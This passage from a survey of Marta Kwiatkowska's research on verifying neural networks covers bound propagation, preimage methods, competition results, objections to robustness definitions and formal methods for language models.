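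Cardelli and colleagues tested this check on a network with 512 hidden nodes that distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens, again letting only a small patch of the image vary. They compared three approximations of the distribution over the weights, because the exact distribution is impossible to compute. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, while variational inference here assumes a normal distribution. With both methods, the probability of robustness fell smoothly as the region grew. With Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, the probability dropped abruptly from 1 to 0, almost as if the weights were fixed. All three had similar accuracy, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference.

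The guarantee covers the error from drawing only a few hundred networks, but not the error from approximating the distribution. The disagreement between the three methods suggests that the approximation error can be large.

Cardelli and colleagues also examined networks for all ten digits and for two classes of traffic sign, but they tested these with known attacks instead of the verifier, so the results measure resistance to those attacks and prove nothing about other inputs. On the traffic signs, the network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was the most robust but in some cases less accurate than the others. Kwiatkowska contrasts this trade-off with Gaussian processes, another family of probabilistic models, whose robustness increases with training. She offers no explanation and calls for more research.

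### From perception to reasoning

Kwiatkowska ends the CONCUR paper by asking for more than any of these methods provides. She writes that machine learning has concentrated on narrow tasks such as vision and speech recognition, and that the resulting systems cannot reason about interventions and counterfactuals. An intervention is a deliberate action whose effect one wants to predict, and a counterfactual is what would have happened if something had been different. A proof of local robustness can establish that a car's network still recognises a red light when the image is noisy, but not whether braking a second earlier would have prevented a collision. The game models of 2016 could represent the choice of when to brake, because they include the car's actions and their consequences.

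She also wants synthesis methods that make machine learning components correct by construction, and probabilistic guarantees that properly account for the learning process. The Bayesian work is a first step toward the guarantees, but the paper has no separate section on synthesis.

The CONCUR paper acknowledges a grant for FUN2MODEL, a project that pursues much of this agenda. According to the University of Oxford, the European Research Council granted Kwiatkowska 2.4 million euros over five years to move from "function-based" to "model-based" reasoning. Function-based systems, such as image classifiers, learn associations in data, whereas model-based reasoning deals with causes, beliefs and goals.

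*Robust deep learning that ensures safe and fair autonomous agents*, the project's entry in the European Union's CORDIS research database, describes existing work on robustness as limited to simple properties and perception tasks. The planned work includes verification and synthesis techniques for complex decisions based on machine learning, and a compositional, game-based framework for interacting agents. It is expected to require "a fundamental shift towards Bayesian methods". The plan also covers models of what people believe and agents that have only partial information. Both were among the seven challenges of 2016, but the systems analysed would now also contain trained networks.

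## 2021 to 2026: later overviews and progress on the open problems

*When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska's 2023 overview with Zhang, is based on a keynote she gave in Warsaw during FUN2MODEL. She and Zhang sort verification methods by direction. Forward methods start from a set of inputs and bound the outputs, while backward methods start from the desired outputs and work out which inputs lead to them.

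Kwiatkowska and Zhang demonstrate both algorithms on the small network from the background section. They let x₁ and x₂ take any value between −1 and 1 and ask whether y₁ ≥ y₂ holds on this whole square. The short proof in that section shows that it does, so readers can check each algorithm's answer.

### Forward: bound propagation

A ReLU is hard to analyse only if its input h can be either negative or positive. If h lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the output lies between two straight lines:

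αh ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. Bound propagation replaces each such ReLU with these lines. Everything else in the network is linear already, so the algorithm can carry linear bounds from layer to layer.

In the example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both range from −2 to 2, so z₁ is at most (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and z₂ is at most (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. Hence

z₁ + 3z₂ ≤ 2x₁ − x₂ + 4

which is at most 7 on the square. The true maximum is 6. Bounding z₁ and z₂ separately would give 8, because it ignores the fact that they depend on the same two inputs. For the lower bounds, α = 0 gives z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0, and the same line gives z₄ ≥ 0. It follows that y₁ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≤ 0, which proves the property on the whole square.

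In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true ReLUs accumulate, so the final bounds can be too loose to prove a true property. Branch and bound then splits the problem, either by treating the two cases of one ReLU separately or by dividing the input region. Each part has narrower ranges, so its lines are tighter. Repeated splitting eventually determines whether any given property of a ReLU network holds, but in the worst case the number of parts grows exponentially.

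### Backward: preimages

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of inputs that the network maps into it. An exact method works backward through the layers and treats every combination of ReLU cases separately. For the small network, this produces 16 polytopes (regions with flat sides) that together cover the square. With many ReLUs, the number of polytopes becomes unmanageable.

Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska therefore approximate the preimage from inside. Their algorithm computes a linear function that never exceeds y₁ − y₂ and keeps the inputs for which this function is at least zero. Every input it keeps satisfies the property, but some inputs it leaves out may satisfy it too. If it keeps too few, it splits the region and repeats the computation.

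Kwiatkowska and Zhang require that the property hold on at least 90% of the square. After one split the algorithm has proved it for 94.3%, which is enough. Since the property in fact holds everywhere, 94.3% is a proven lower bound on a true share of 100%, and the missing 5.7% contains no wrong decisions. How much the method misses depends on the lines. Setting α = 1 for z₁ and z₂ gives

y₁ − y₂ ≥ 12x₁ − 6x₂

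which proves the property on only half of the square, whereas α = 0 proves it on all of it. The algorithm adjusts these slopes automatically to enlarge the region it can prove.

Such a percentage is most useful when a yes-or-no check has failed and an engineer wants to know how badly. But it measures volume, so it weights every point equally. An attacker looks for the points that fail, and a real camera may produce them more often than their share of the volume.

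### The challenges of 2023 and 2025

Kwiatkowska and Zhang end with seven challenges:

| Challenge | Limitation in 2023 | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond norm-bounded changes | Most methods limit only the size of pixel changes | Similarity measures that suit the task, covering moving objects or changes of light |
| Beyond supervised learning | Definitions of robustness need labelled data, which is expensive | Definitions based on the quality of what a network has learned |
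| Scalability | Tools handle only low-dimensional models | Support for more inputs, deeper networks and more activation functions |
| Efficiency against precision | Exact methods are slow, and fast statistical estimates may be unsound | Combinations such as bound propagation with branch and bound |
| Compositionality | Tools treat a network as a single block | Modular networks and assume-guarantee reasoning |
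| Calibrated uncertainty | Ordinary networks can be overconfident, and Bayesian methods do not scale | Uncertainty measures that users can rely on |
| Robust learning | A network that fails certification may need expensive retraining | Training that guarantees robustness |

Scalability and assume-guarantee reasoning were already problems for the hand-built models of 2016. In the overview, Kwiatkowska and Zhang also want explanations to be as robust as decisions. A robust explanation is a set of words or pixels that guarantees the decision no matter how the rest of the input changes within fixed limits. For example, the word "delighted" is enough to guarantee that the network classifies "Is delighted by the beautiful weather" as positive.

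In May 2025 Kwiatkowska lectured at CWI, a research institute in Amsterdam. Her subject had moved from single decisions to policies, the rules by which a system acts repeatedly. *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis* (Kwiatkowska, 2025), the slides for the lecture, still lists scalability, robust learning and the need for "semantic methods, not pixel-based perturbations". She adds support for interaction with human decision makers, and says that models are becoming more complex while the uptake of certification lags. Compositionality and robustness without labels are no longer on the list, although neither is solved. Work on compositionality has begun, and in 2026 the team behind the verifier NeuralSAT published an assume-guarantee method for neural networks.

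### How far verification scales

The best evidence on scale comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verification programs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 programs on 30 sets.

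The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. A deliberately simple program without branch and bound settled 1,551, so almost half of the problems are now easy.

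The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 for each of the aircraft networks that Reluplex handled in 2017. Size alone is a poor measure of difficulty, though, because some of the 18 problems for the large network allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers in the competition, which use the architecture behind today's language models, are mostly very small. The main transformer benchmark contains two, with two or three layers, at most 76,000 parameters and an accuracy of about 60%, because the proposers shrank them to make verification feasible.

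Another set of problems shows the trade-off between accuracy and certified robustness. Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers with a method designed to make certification easier. One classified 83.5% of small colour photographs correctly, but α,β-CROWN could certify only 66.0% against changes of up to 2/255 in every pixel value. A version trained for changes of up to 8/255 reached 57.2% accuracy, with 35.5% certified. Over six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each, leaving images that may well be robust but have not been proved so.

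### Uncertainty and learning from data

In 2019 Cardelli and colleagues estimated the robustness of Bayesian neural networks by sampling weights. Later methods compute certified bounds on the probability of a safe decision. Kwiatkowska shows results for medical images from a pneumonia dataset and comments, "limited scalability, more progress needed". Her group also certifies the average over the worst 5% of cases. For example, if the correct class leads by 0.4 in 95% of cases and trails by 0.2 in the other 5%, the overall average lead of 0.37 looks safe, but the average over the worst 5% is −0.2.

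The group also uses Bayesian networks to model a controller's surroundings. The network learns from recorded interactions how the system responds to each action, and the analysis then bounds the probability of reaching a goal without hitting an obstacle. This addresses the 2016 problem of learning models from data. As with a hand-built Markov chain, the result still depends on how well the model represents the real system.

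Data can also mislead a policy about cause and effect. In an example from the lecture, a popular conference raises both the price of air tickets and the number sold. A program that learns only the association might predict that raising prices would increase sales. The remedy is an instrument, a variable that affects sales only through the price, such as the cost of jet fuel. Shao and colleagues, working with Kwiatkowska, proved that their method converges to the true causal effect under mild conditions. With a valid instrument, the method partly provides the reasoning about interventions that she asked for in 2019.

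### Games with neural perception

In the game models of 2016, a car's controller sees the complete state. In a neuro-symbolic game, a neural network maps the agent's continuous surroundings to one of finitely many percepts, and the agent chooses its action based on the percept and its own internal state. For example, the network in a parking car may map the car's exact position to a grid cell.

The algorithm can solve such games by computing the preimage of each percept, which is the set of positions that produce it. For a ReLU network, this set is a collection of polytopes. Value iteration can then assign values to whole regions instead of single points, splitting the regions further at each step.

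This version still assumes full observation. When an agent knows only its percepts, the algorithm must use beliefs, which are probability distributions over the possible states. In Kwiatkowska's main example, a car uses a network trained on video to predict whether a pedestrian intends to cross. The car chooses its acceleration and tries to avoid a crash, while the pedestrian tries to cause one and knows the full state. The algorithm computes lower and upper bounds on the value of the game and tightens them for as long as it runs.

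Her group avoids the undecidability of such problems by discounting, which gives later events less weight, so that a finite calculation can approximate the answer as closely as desired. The drawback is that a crash far in the future counts for less than an immediate one. The examples are also small, and the parking problem with partial information uses a four-by-four grid.

The other gap in the 2016 models concerns people. According to CORDIS's *From FUnction-based TO MOdel-based automated probabilistic reasoning for DEep Learning*, a progress report on FUN2MODEL up to March 2024, the project built a game model of human reasoning. In an experiment on trust, people played against a program that used this model to make its decisions.

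### Can training guarantee robustness?

Certification comes after training, and a failed check does not show how to repair the network. Kwiatkowska would prefer training methods that produce robust models in the first place. Gourdeau and colleagues proved in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) that no such method works for every distribution of data, except in trivial cases.

For example, suppose inputs are pairs of bits, all the data consist of the pair 00, and the true rule is either "always answer 0" or "answer with the first bit". Both rules give 0 for 00, so the learner can't tell them apart, however much data it has. This is harmless in ordinary learning, because the learner will only see 00. But an adversary who may flip one bit can change 00 to 10, for which the two rules give different answers, and the learner can only guess which is right.

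The theorem requires the learned rule to agree with the true one throughout the region around an input. Local robustness, as the certification tools define it, only requires the network's answer to stay the same across that region, so a network that always gives the same answer is trivially robust. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee that locally robust networks are right near every input, but it does not rule out training such networks.

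Robust learning is more feasible under assumptions about the data. Gourdeau and colleagues showed that simple rules can be learned robustly and efficiently under some distributions, including the uniform one. According to CORDIS, these positive results apply to strings of bits and assume an adversary with limited power. Kwiatkowska and Zhang hope to extend them to neural networks, and robust learning was still on Kwiatkowska's list in 2025.

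### Objections and replies

In *The King is Naked* (2022), La Malfa and Kwiatkowska criticize the usual definition of robustness for text, which requires a classifier's answer to stay the same when someone replaces words with similar ones. They argue that this misses what matters in language. Models trained to resist word substitution were fragile when the syntax or meaning changed, for example through simple negation. Substitution can also produce nonsense. In an attack shown in Kwiatkowska's Warsaw slides, the headline "Dell exits lowend China consumer PC market" becomes a string that begins "parsons misses founds".

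One reply is to define the region by meaning. For a benchmark in VNN-COMP, Casadio and colleagues generate paraphrases of a sentence, convert each into a list of 30 numbers and have the verifier check the smallest box that contains all the lists. The sentences include ways of asking a chatbot whether it is human. This is closer to what users care about, but the proof covers only a small classifier that receives the numbers, not the language model that produces them. A new paraphrase may also fall outside the box.

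A more general objection is that a proof about small changes to an input does not prove that a system is safe. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, calls safety a property of systems, which depends on backups and human oversight as well as on the network. Suppose a car's camera network makes ten decisions a second and errs once in 100,000 decisions, or about every 2.8 hours. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on the rest of the car. Zhao argues that outside hostile settings the proportion of adversarial examples matters more than whether one exists, because engineers can use the proportion to calculate a failure rate for the system.

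In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) go further and say that existing methods cannot achieve provable guarantees for such systems. Their co-author Xiaowei Huang worked with Kwiatkowska on the 2016 verification method. They propose a monitor that compares each decision with records of good and bad behaviour and rejects those that resemble the bad ones. This would give a statistical guarantee that, with high confidence, the error rate stays below a set limit. But they leave deriving the combined guarantee to future work, and it would hold only while the data in operation follow the assumed distribution.

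Kwiatkowska largely accepts the point about systems. In Warsaw she presented the safety of a decision as one part of a larger assurance process, and in Amsterdam she called for "integrated processes", not just verification. Her games with neural perception partly address the point by analysing the car's actions and perception together. A worst-case proof remains the right tool for the perception network itself when an attacker chooses the input.

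Finally, the verifiers themselves can be wrong. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built 225 problems with known answers to test five verifiers. In some, the first layers map the entire input region to a single point, so the network makes the same decision for every input in that region. Several of the verifiers wrongly reported adversarial examples, often because of rounding tolerances. Using a separate set of non-robust networks, Troxell and colleagues also found a bug that made one verifier report such networks as robust, which is the more dangerous error. The developers have since fixed the bug.

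Rounding causes a deeper problem. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers round, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out that proofs about the exact network therefore do not carry over to the program that runs, and that other researchers have found counterexamples to such proofs.

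Anyone can check a claimed adversarial example by running the network on it, but a claim of robustness needs other evidence. Cordeiro and colleagues recommend that verifiers output a proof that a small, separately verified program can check. Some verifiers already do this, and Ladner and colleagues list making proofs compulsory as a long-term goal for VNN-COMP. Checking proofs would catch bugs in the verifier, but it would not account for the difference between exact and rounded arithmetic unless the proof also covered rounding.

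### Language models and mathematical reasoning

None of the verifiers in the competition can handle anything close to a full-size language model, so researchers have turned to other kinds of guarantee. In *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, a keynote abstract from June, Singh (2026) disputes the common view that formal methods are too rigid for such models. He describes methods that certify whether a model writes secure code or produces catastrophic answers in conversation, and says they generalise better than benchmarks or red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Other methods constrain a model's output during generation, or construct agents that provably obey stated rules. The abstract contains no figures. In each case, the guarantee's value depends on whether the formal rule matches what people mean by "secure" or "catastrophic", the same specification problem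 that arose with image classifiers in 2016.

These systems can also do more than Kwiatkowska's account of AI suggests. In 2019 she described machine learning as concentrated on narrow tasks, and in the 2023 slides she wrote that neural networks lack deductive reasoning. Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof in November 2026 that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The exponent describes how quickly the work of multiplying two matrices grows with their size. Decades of research had lowered the best known upper bound from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the answer to be 2.

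Even systems that reason well need verification, because they can still make mistakes. In mathematics, a program can catch these mistakes by checking every step of a proof. OpenAI formalised the exponent in one such program, Lean, so nobody has to trust the network that found the proof. Where such a checker exists, verifying the answer is much easier than verifying the network. No program can check in the same way whether a camera image shows a red light, so for that task the assurance has to come from the network or the system around it.
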